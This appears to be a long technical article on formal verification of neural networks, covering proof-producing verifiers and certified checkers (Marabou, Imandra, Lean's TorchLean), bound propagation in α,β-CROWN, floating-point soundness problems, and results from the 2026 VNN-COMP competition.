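The digit network is the largest of the three but has the shortest proofs, perhaps because its specifications cover only small regions around single images. Proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

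Trimming also affects which queries Marabou can answer. The untrimmed version, given 16 gigabytes of memory, ran out of it on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance queries. Discarding unused lemmas during the search, without the slack step, eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved queries from 82 to 107, although 29 others then hit the five-hour time limit.

### Who checks the checker?

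Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a proof-producing verifier is only as reliable as its checker. The 2022 checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so in principle it could accept a leaf whose total was negative only because of rounding.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote Marabou's C++ proof checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length and can prove theorems about the checker's own code. On five collision-avoidance proofs, the C++ checker took between 3 and 15 seconds, while the Imandra version took between 5 and 37 minutes, or about 150 times as long. A faster mode took less than a minute per proof, but it accepted every lemma without checking it, and lemmas make up most of a proof.

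*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new version of the checker, called Imarabou. It proves that if a Farkas vector passes the check, the linear constraints have no solution, that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that each of the lemma rules, now eight, is valid.

Despite the paper's title, these three results don't prove that the whole checker is correct. Desmartin and colleagues left the necessary theorem for future work: whenever Imarabou accepts a tree, no counterexample exists. The code that goes through the tree could therefore still contain a mistake. Imarabou was also very slow, averaging about 106 seconds on 90 queries about a robot-navigation network, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. That is roughly 2,000 times as long, and far longer than Marabou needed to find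 the proofs. The researchers attribute much of the gap to data structures they chose for ease of reasoning, so a faster version may be possible.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, producing proofs for an existing, independent checker called Carcara. The paper's verifier, also called PICID, combines Marabou with a SAT solver and translates the reasoning of both into Alethe, a standard proof format. Carcara then checks the result in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is mature, widely used and much smaller than PICID. Over 99% of PICID's proofs passed.

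PICID also gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the mistake. This is better evidence for the value of certificates than the 77 rejected leaves, where Marabou's conclusion was right. The format helps here by allowing *holes*, which are steps that PICID marks as unproved when Marabou can't produce a valid Farkas vector for a case. A proof with holes is incomplete until a more reliable solver fills them.

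Marabou preprocesses the network and the specification before the search starts, and this step is still part of the trusted base because neither the 2022 proofs nor PICID's cover it. The certificate therefore applies to the constraints that preprocessing produces. If preprocessing introduced a false bound, such as the cap of 0.5 on b₁ in the small example, Carcara could check every later step correctly and still accept a false claim about the network.

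### Certificates made of fractions

Marabou's checker works only with Marabou's proofs, because it depends on that solver's lemma rules. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) develops the idea that any solver could export its evidence as a list of fractions.

Gokavarapu writes all constraints as inequalities, A·v ≤ b, and uses two kinds of certificate, both vectors y with no negative entries. The first, a Farkas vector, proves a contradiction. It must satisfy y·A = 0 and y·b < 0, so that the inequalities add up to the false statement that 0 is at most some negative number. The second proves that a new inequality, c·v ≤ τ, follows from the old ones, and must satisfy y·A = c and y·b ≤ τ. A solver can use it to justify a tighter bound without naming a rule.

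One of the paper's examples has two units, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − ¾), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The claim is that z₁ + z₂ never exceeds ½. On this range, the graph of each ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4. The certificate is (¼, ¼, 1, 1):

¼ × (x₁ ≤ 1)

¼ × (x₂ ≤ 1)

1 × (z₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0)

1 × (z₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0)

These add up to z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½. The proof needs no splits, even though each unit can be on or off.

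Gokavarapu also proves that contradictory inequalities in d variables have a Farkas vector with at most d + 1 nonzero entries. The evidence for one leaf can therefore stay short however many inequalities the solver has generated, although this doesn't limit the number of leaves.

The scheme exists only on paper, with small worked examples and no tests on trained networks. Its two checking procedures assume that the linear inequalities are correct. A complete checker would have to confirm them too, so it would still need some built-in rules for ReLUs, though fewer than Marabou's checker has. Some verifiers have no such evidence to export. Komendantskaya warns that newer verifiers offering probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of certificates that Marabou did.

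### Does a proof tree explain anything?

A proof tree gives a complete reason why a specification holds, but the trees for ACAS Xu are hard to call explanations. After trimming, the average proof still contains about 53,000 vectors, each with an entry for each of several hundred equations. A reader who got through them all would learn little about how the network avoids collisions. The tree follows the order in which Marabou searched, and choosing splits differently would have produced a different tree for the same claim. Trimming removed more than 80% of the vectors without affecting the conclusion, so most of the original record wasn't needed to prove the claim.

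The small example has the same problem, although its tree has only three leaves. A much better proof starts from the fact that a ReLU never returns a negative number, so f₁ is at least 0. Then b₂ = −2f₁ is at most 0, so the second unit is always off and y is 0.

This argument doesn't use the ranges of x₁ and x₂, so it shows that the network returns 0 for every pair of inputs. That is a far stronger claim than the one Marabou was asked to prove. Two leaves of the three-leaf tree rely on x₁ being at least 2 and x₂ being at most 1, so a reader of that proof could conclude that the result depends on those limits. If we let x₁ go down to 1, the first leaf's total rises to 0 and its Farkas vector stops working, although the claim remains true.

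Marabou's proof format can express the better argument as a tree with one node and one lemma, namely that the second unit's output is 0 because its input is never positive. A checker would accept either proof, since it tests only whether the steps are valid. A prover that detected this property of the network could therefore supply the shorter proof without any change to the checker.

Lemmas are the most promising part of a proof tree for this purpose. They describe what happens inside the network, like the invariants that Necula and Lee's proofs needed for loops. But each of Marabou's lemmas bounds only one unit. PICID can also learn *conflict clauses*, each of which rules out counterexamples with a certain combination of units on or off. It derives them by tracing a contradiction back to the splits that caused it, then uses them to skip other parts of the search where the same combination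 comes up. Such a clause resembles the earlier fact that the three-unit network's first two units are never both above zero, which halved the bound. It is also closer to what people mean by a reason, because it covers many cases at once.

Even so, neither lemmas nor clauses show what a unit represents. A clause might establish that units 17 and 204 can't both be on in any counterexample, but it wouldn't show that one of them responds to aircraft approaching from the left. The proof doesn't need that information, and Marabou has no way of finding it.

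## Linear bounds checked in the Lean proof assistant

Marabou's proofs are long mainly because every split on a ReLU can double the number of cases. The strongest verifiers delay splitting as long as they can. They first use *bound propagation*, which calculates limits on each unit's output over all the allowed inputs at once. Often the limits on the network's output already prove the claim. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the best-known implementation, α,β-CROWN, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The tool won the 2026 competition for network verifiers.

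### From intervals to lines

Take the first two units of the earlier three-unit network:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5.

*Interval bound propagation* calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits of the units before it. As before, these limits show only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The bound is too loose because it allows both units to return 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

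Lines do better than fixed limits. Gokavarapu's example bounded each ReLU by the straight line that joins the endpoints of its graph, and the same step here gives:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding these cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, which proves the claim without a split. Earlier, we needed the fact that the two units are never both above zero to get this bound. The lines make that fact unnecessary because they bound each unit in terms of x.

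In general, suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Otherwise the unit is *unstable*, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The CROWN method uses these lines to work backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last layer and replaces each unit with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, a unit with a positive weight gets its upper line and a unit with a negative weight gets its lower line. CROWN then rewrites each z in terms of the layer before and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear formula, whose largest value over a box of inputs is found by setting each input to whichever of its limits makes the formula larger.

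One such pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training. CROWN needs l and u for every unit before it can draw the lines. It can get them by running the same procedure with each earlier unit as the output.

### Slopes and splits

Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but the best choice depends on the claim. Suppose x is again between −1 and 1 and we want to show that ReLU(x) − x is never negative. With α = 1, the lower bound is x − x = 0, which proves the claim. With α = 0, the bound is −x, which can be as low as −1. For ReLU(x) + x/2, α = 0 is better because it gives the true minimum of −1/2, while α = 1 gives −3/2. The "α" in the tool's name refers to its search for good slopes, which it adjusts step by step, as training adjusts weights.

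Sometimes no slope is good enough. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½)

which climbs from 0 to ½ and stays there. The claim is that g never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. Using the upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second, we get

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − ½)

The best slope is ½, which gives a bound of ¾. The claim is true, but this method can't prove it in one pass.

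The verifier therefore splits on the first unit. If x ≤ 0, both units return 0 and so does g. If x ≥ 0, the first unit returns x, and taking α = 1 for the second gives g ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. In both cases g is below 0.6. *Branch and bound* repeats this process, splitting any case where the linear bounds don't prove the claim.

In this example the split also halves the range of inputs, because the first unit's input is x. The input z of a unit deep inside a network depends on many of the network's inputs, so the condition z ≥ 0 doesn't restrict them to a smaller box. The "β" part of the tool handles such conditions with multipliers. In a branch where z ≥ 0, adding βz with β ≥ 0 can't lower the output, so any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the output. The tool searches for the β that gives the lowest bound. These multipliers serve much the same purpose as the entries of Marabou's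 Farkas vectors.

α,β-CROWN can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. One of its rules is to cut along the input whose range, multiplied by its coefficient in the linear formula, is largest. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. The tool usually starts with a quick search for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of bounds, and splits only if neither settles the question.

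### What goes into the certificate

The whole certificate for g fits in a small table.

| Branch | Range of x | Range of x − ½ | ReLU(x) is at most | ReLU(x − ½) is at least | g is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | −1 to 0 | −3/2 to −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | −½ to ½ | x | x − ½ | ½ |

A checker first confirms that the two branches cover every x from −1 to 1. It recalculates the ranges from the network's weights and confirms that each line is valid over its range. For a lower line through zero, it only has to check that the slope is between 0 and 1. Then it adds up the lines and compares the results with 0.6, and like Marabou's checker, it does no searching at any step.

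A badly chosen slope can weaken a bound but can't make it false, so nobody needs to trust the search for slopes, which is one of the more complicated parts of the verifier. Wrong ranges are more dangerous because if the certificate gave a unit too narrow a range, the unit's lines might not enclose the ReLU. The checker therefore has to derive the ranges itself.

### One definition of the network

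George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) brought this kind of checking to Lean with *TorchLean*, a library for writing, training and verifying neural networks. TorchLean represents a network as a list of operations, such as multiplying by a table of weights or applying ReLU, and defines each operation mathematically. The code that runs the network, the code that bounds it and the theorems about it all refer to the same list. Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to ONNX, and pass the file to a verifier that has its own interpretation of each operation. TorchLean's definitions work for several kinds of number, including exact real numbers, intervals and a bit-by-bit simulation of 32-bit arithmetic.

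George and colleagues prove in Lean that the interval bounds are correct for a supported set of operations, meaning that if the inputs lie within their limits, so does every value in the network. For CROWN's linear bounds, the proofs cover only some operations. They also prove that translating a program into the list preserves its meaning, but only for programs that run straight from input to output.

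TorchLean treats α,β-CROWN and similar tools as untrusted provers. They export a file of ranges, lines and slopes, and a checker written in Lean recalculates each unit's bounds from those of the units before it. The file may state a looser bound than the checker finds, but not a tighter one. (George and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the two must match.)

The file can also include a "β" for each ReLU, but this tag only marks the unit as on, off or undecided. The checker accepts "on" or "off" only if it already follows from the unit's range, so the tag can't replace the multiplier that α,β-CROWN uses. A certificate can split the input region into boxes, each with its own bounds. It isn't clear how a certificate could record a split on a hidden unit, because such a split doesn't generally correspond to a box.

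George and colleagues tried the system on 30 claims about networks that read handwritten digits, taken from a competition benchmark.

| Method | Where it ran | Claims proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.1 |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.6 |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.2 |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean | 13 | 8.4 |

Lean therefore did not confirm at least seven of the outside tool's 13 results. Importing the tool's slopes saved time but led to no new proofs. George and colleagues suggest that the certificates would also need better intermediate bounds or a list of splits.

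In the six successful cases, a program written in Lean reported that the claims hold, but Lean's kernel didn't check a proof of them. To save time, the program used ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is opaque to the kernel.

The other networks were also small. One, a classifier of 8-by-8 images of digits, had no hidden layer and so no ReLUs to approximate. The checker certified 318 of 360 test images against small changes to their pixels, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per image. Another was a controller network 100 units wide. One stage of its training took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with simulated 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

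The trusted base includes Lean, the Python script that converts ONNX files into TorchLean's format, and any GPU code used to run the network. TorchLean has a theorem, for instance, that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention on GPUs, gives the same result as ordinary attention. But its formal definition of FlashAttention leaves out how the GPU divides up the work, so the theorem doesn't apply to any actual GPU program.

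### Planted counterexamples

Checking is useful only if verifiers make mistakes, and it is hard to tell how often they do. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, usually nobody knows whether the claim is true. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every claim in a benchmark of image transformers, but those results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from networks with known counterexamples. They picked an input near the edge of each test region and trained the network to misclassify that input but correctly classify any nearby inputs that a search for counterexamples found. They kept only the planted counterexamples that much stronger searches then failed to find, which left 206 across 26 small networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these regions has a bug.

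α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both reported such proofs for two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. In these networks it didn't, so the library silently calculated bounds for a different network. Comparing the two verifiers with each other could easily have missed the mistake, because they shared it. A certificate checker with its own correct definition of pooling would have rejected the bounds. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

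The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, 10 for a network with a smooth activation function and 19 for two small vision transformers. Its developers suspected a fault in how it communicates with an outside solver, but nobody has found the exact cause. The proofs described in the previous section wouldn't have helped, since their rules cover only ReLUs. Marabou's 2024 version and a fourth tool, PyRAT, reported no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

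Zhou and colleagues included regions without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume every claim was false. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every claim is false, which makes scoring simpler but cheating easier. A benchmark can expose only the bugs that its own networks trigger, whereas a certificate lets a checker test each new answer.

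### The network that actually runs

The pooling bug came from a misunderstanding of what an operation does. ONNX's documentation is vague enough to allow many such mistakes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its only explanation of convolution, one of the most common image operations, is that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

Mistakes can also happen before the input reaches the network. If a proof covers pixel values from 0 to 1 and the camera software supplies values from 0 to 255, the proof is still correct but does not apply to the pictures the network receives. Engineers often *quantise* a trained network, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The quantised network computes a different function, so it needs its own proof or an equivalence certificate.

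Rounding is harder to avoid. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a simple example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In 64-bit arithmetic, a computer that works from left to right can calculate

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

because it has no room to store the 1 next to such a large number. But it calculates

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input. *TAO* (2025) lists other causes, such as software that merges several operations into one.

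These differences are usually tiny, but a proof in exact arithmetic may leave no margin for them. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can produce counterexamples to robustness claims that a verifier has proved. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) addresses this problem for a method that needs less computation than CROWN. The method calculates one constant L for the whole network, such that moving an input by a distance d changes the top-scoring class's lead over any other class by at most L·d. If its lead over every other class at x is more than L·ε, no input within distance ε of x can change the answer.

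This method has a lot of slack because L has to cover the worst case anywhere, but the slack doesn't always absorb the rounding. Murray tested a certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, and he found false certificates for all three image networks he tried. For networks trained in the normal way, these involved changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. His search found no false certificates at the usual values of ε.

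The certifier did worse when Murray assumed that an adversary controlled the weights. He produced networks that were nearly as accurate as the originals but for which the certifier issued false certificates on ordinary test images at the usual values of ε. His search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, depending on the network, and it may have missed other false ones. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Rounding may be a minor concern for a company that trains and verifies its own network, but it matters more in the setting proof-carrying code was meant for, where the host doesn't trust the producer.

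Rounding also complicates counterexamples, because running the network on a different machine may not reproduce the violation. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly overstepped the specification. One tool could therefore prove a claim that another refuted, and the judges might in principle have had to count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, and the judges run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the claim.

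### Allowing for rounding

A verifier can make its own rounding safe by always rounding outwards, with upper limits rounded up and lower limits rounded down. If it kept three digits, it would store an upper limit of 2/3 as 0.667 and a lower limit of 2/3 as 0.666, so the stored range would contain the true one. TorchLean includes interval arithmetic of this kind, with proofs that the basic operations are sound.

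The Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but calculating with them is slow. Calculating the quantities that go into L exactly took tens of hours for one of Murray's networks. When he did the same calculation in 64-bit arithmetic and tracked the largest possible rounding error, it took under 20 seconds and gave almost identical results.

Neither approach covers rounding in the network itself. As Szász and colleagues stress, a verifier that works in perfect arithmetic has still verified only the idealised network. Murray's solution is to require a larger lead:

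lead at x > L·ε + E

E is an upper bound on how far rounding can shift the lead, at x and at every input within ε of it. He proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

For five of Murray's six main networks, allowing for 32-bit rounding reduced the share of certified test inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. For the sixth, a classifier of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%. Murray raised it to 33% by running that network in higher precision beforehand and measuring its rounding errors. Allowing for 64-bit rounding did not reduce the share of certified inputs. In 16-bit arithmetic he couldn't certify any inputs, which is a serious limitation because large models often run at 16 bits or fewer.

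Such allowances for rounding weaken bound propagation more. When ERAN, an older verifier that propagates linear bounds, accounted for rounding in a network that reads handwritten characters, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and ERAN certified fell from 54.5% to 0.7%, even though Murray had adjusted the tool to undercount the 32-bit errors. ERAN adds an allowance at each multiplication, and the allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

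Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of some small unit, might avoid this problem. Sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow, and Szász and colleagues point out that the rounding errors have a known limit. A network quantised this way may therefore be easier to verify as it actually runs.

TorchLean simulates the machine's 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, including special cases such as infinity and negative zero. George and colleagues prove that, as long as the results stay finite, each basic operation in the simulation gives the exact answer rounded to the nearest 32-bit number. A proof can then add up the largest possible rounding errors through the network. Applying the result to a real chip still requires assuming that the chip matches the simulation, including the order in which it adds numbers. TorchLean can state this assumption as an explicit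 condition of the theorem.

Transformers need a further assumption about how exponentials are computed, because softmax uses them to produce attention weights. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the results of addition and multiplication but largely leaves exponentials to software libraries, so two machines that follow the standard can compute slightly different attention weights. TorchLean has its own fixed version of the exponential for running networks inside Lean, but a deployed model will probably use a different one.

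## What the 2026 verification competition could and could not prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers try to determine whether the same claims about neural networks hold, using machines that cost the same to rent. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The results, which Ladner and colleagues published in November, are the best available measure of what verifiers can do, but they are weaker evidence than they look because a tool can report that a claim holds without supplying a proof.

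### Ten points for an answer, minus 150 for a mistake

Each *instance* in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2026 there were 3,618 instances covering 553 networks. The people who proposed the networks also set the time limits, which averaged from 20 seconds to an hour per instance, depending on the networks. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the claim or refutes it with a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and none for giving up.

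If every wrong answer were penalised, a tool that is right with probability p would gain 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering would raise its expected score only if p were above 15/16, or about 94%. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count "holds" as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Suppose the other tools find one for only a tenth of the false claims. A tool that guesses "holds" at even odds would then lose 150 points 5% of the time and gain 10 points the other 95%, for an average gain of 2 points.

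α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation tool described in the previous section, came first. The table shows its results on the 24 benchmarks of the main track, ordered by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the largest network. The last column counts wrong answers from all the tools, including counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. It leaves out Agate, an unfinished newcomer that gave 955 wrong answers, at least partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

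| Networks | Parameters, up to | Inputs, up to | Proved | Refuted | Not solved | Wrong answers, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Lattice networks | 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Database and video streaming | 37 million | 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
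| Photographs, 100 classes | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 1.7 million | 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 12,000 | 14 | 45 | 1 | 9 |
| Malware | 1.5 million | 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Images, 30-second limit | 1.1 million | 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 0 |
| Distorted digits | 855,000 | 792 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
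| Power grids | 680,000 | 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | 625,000 | 3,000 | 96 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 262,000 | 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 4 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 140 |
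| Control safety | 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detector | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Certified training | – | – | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these 3,373 instances, or 94%, and all 245 in a smaller second track. The percentage is somewhat flattering, since nearly a third of the instances concern two sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each. Many others are easy too. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds without ever splitting, solved 1,551.

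Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN missed, 77 involve vision transformers, and most of the rest involve image classifiers. No tool proved any claim about the traffic-sign networks, most of whose weights can only be 1 or −1.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet16 instances but only 62% of the vision transformer instances, even though VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the competition. The VGGNet16 specifications range from changing one pixel to changing every input. α,β-CROWN took less than 30 seconds on each of 15 VGGNet16 instances, but between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on each of the other three.

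The number of inputs strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. Each image generator takes five numbers, a distance and four noise values, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the original distance. Halving the range of every input gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, which a GPU can handle at once. Doing the same for a small colour photograph gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, far too many to check, so a verifier has to divide the problem another way. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their 67 million weights are zero.

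The size of the region determines how many ReLUs are undecided. Take a unit in the first layer whose input is z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If every xᵢ can move by up to ε from its value in the picture, z can move by up to

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The unit is undecided if z can move by more than its distance from zero. Suppose z is 0.3 for the original picture and each of the 3,072 weights is 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 1/255, z can move by 0.12, so the unit stays on. With ε = 8/255, z can move by 0.96, so the unit could be on or off. If only one pixel may change, only three inputs vary, and z moves by at most 0.03 even if the pixel changes colour completely. A claim about one pixel can therefore be easy to verify, even for a huge network.

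ReluSplitter tests the effect of undecided units directly. It rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided, without changing what the network computes. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) = z, and the unit causes no difficulty. But the same value can be written as

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

Both of these units are undecided, and the linear bounds from the previous section show only that the result is within ½ of z. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, vibecheck, still solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances, but no other tool solved more than 108. So the difficulty of a proof depends on both the function and how the weights compute it.

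Attention is different because it multiplies shares by values that also vary, and splitting their ranges never makes such a product exactly linear. If the share varies over a range of width a and the value over a range of width b, any linear bound on their product is off by at least ab/4 in the middle of those ranges. Halving both ranges only reduces this error to a quarter. Splitting also never makes the exponentials in softmax exactly linear.

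The competition's vision transformers were built to be manageable, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their developers replaced one standard operation with a simpler one and allowed each colour value to change by only 1/255. But they also left out the pictures that a basic version of CROWN could already handle, so 62% understates the success rate on ordinary pictures. Attention is less of an obstacle when a network has few inputs, as the image generators do. Some of them contain transformers, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 generator instances.

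The best tools can now easily settle the standard claims about ACAS Xu, the family of collision-avoidance networks from the section on Marabou. When researchers first posed these claims, some took days to check and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds each. The proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of time on 29 of 180, even with five hours for each. The tools use different methods and machines, so writing proofs explains only part of the difference, but tools can still settle many more claims than they can supply certificates for.

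### The price of a provable network

Developers can make proofs easier by training the network for them. This is called *certified training*, and the method behind one of the 2026 benchmarks minimises a mixture of two errors:

(1 − κ) · (error on deliberately altered pictures) + κ · (worst error that interval bounds allow)

The first term trains the network to withstand attacks. The second pushes the weights towards values for which simple bounds are tight, and κ sets the balance. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed the benchmark, trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures for which the verifier proved that the network gives the right answer throughout the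 region. Here are four of the six networks:

| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The normal network's standard accuracy is more than 11 percentage points lower, and its certified accuracy is another 17.5 points below that. Timeouts account for 6.58 of those 17.5 points, and the other 10.92 come from images for which the network does fail somewhere in the region.

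The wide network is more accurate than the normal one but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be more robust, because the verifier timed out on some claims. If all of those claims were true, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of pictures and the normal one on 72.62%. If they were all false, the figures would be 60.28% and 66.04%. The results therefore don't show which network is more robust, although people may run the verifier to choose between them.

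Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming the bottleneck for this kind of training, because a more robust network is of little use if proving its robustness takes too much computing. He chose 60 of the queries for the competition, favouring hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

### Proofs that nobody has seen

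SobolBox, another entry, samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs it can find, and reports that the claim holds if none of them violates it. It doesn't try to prove the claim, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The judges accepted 204 of them as correct and found only two wrong answers from the tool. On the image generators, they credited SobolBox with nine "holds" answers, while no other tool proved more than eight.

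On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 claims hold, taking about a second for each, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks, which lowered every other tool's score because the organisers scale each benchmark to its best result. ACT's answers may all be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on the photographs with 100 classes it proved 35 claims to α,β-CROWN's 127. The vision transformer benchmark was also unlikely to expose a mistake, because its developers had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample.

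A certificate for each "holds" answer would settle whether that answer is correct, but the rules require evidence only when a tool reports a violation. Ladner and colleagues call certificates for "holds" answers a "longer term goal", the same phrase the organisers used in 2025.

That evidence does expose mistakes. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer was on a SoundnessBench instance that no tool solved, so the answer was presumably a counterexample that failed the check. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on sentence classifiers. If it had given no answer on those instances, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

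### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck finished second with 3,108 instances solved, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people build by telling an AI what they want, often without reading much of the code. They also entered nnenum, a conventional verifier that Bak first published several years ago. It came eleventh, with 58 wrong answers, although they ran it without a GPU and entered it in only about half the benchmarks.

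People usually trust a verifier partly because of its history, including papers about it and users' bug reports. Vibecheck has very little history, yet it performs almost as well as a tool a large team developed over many years. Its clean record is encouraging, but the judges could test its 1,947 "holds" answers in the main track only against counterexamples from other tools. If developers can produce a competitive verifier in two months, there will soon be more verifiers than anyone can review.

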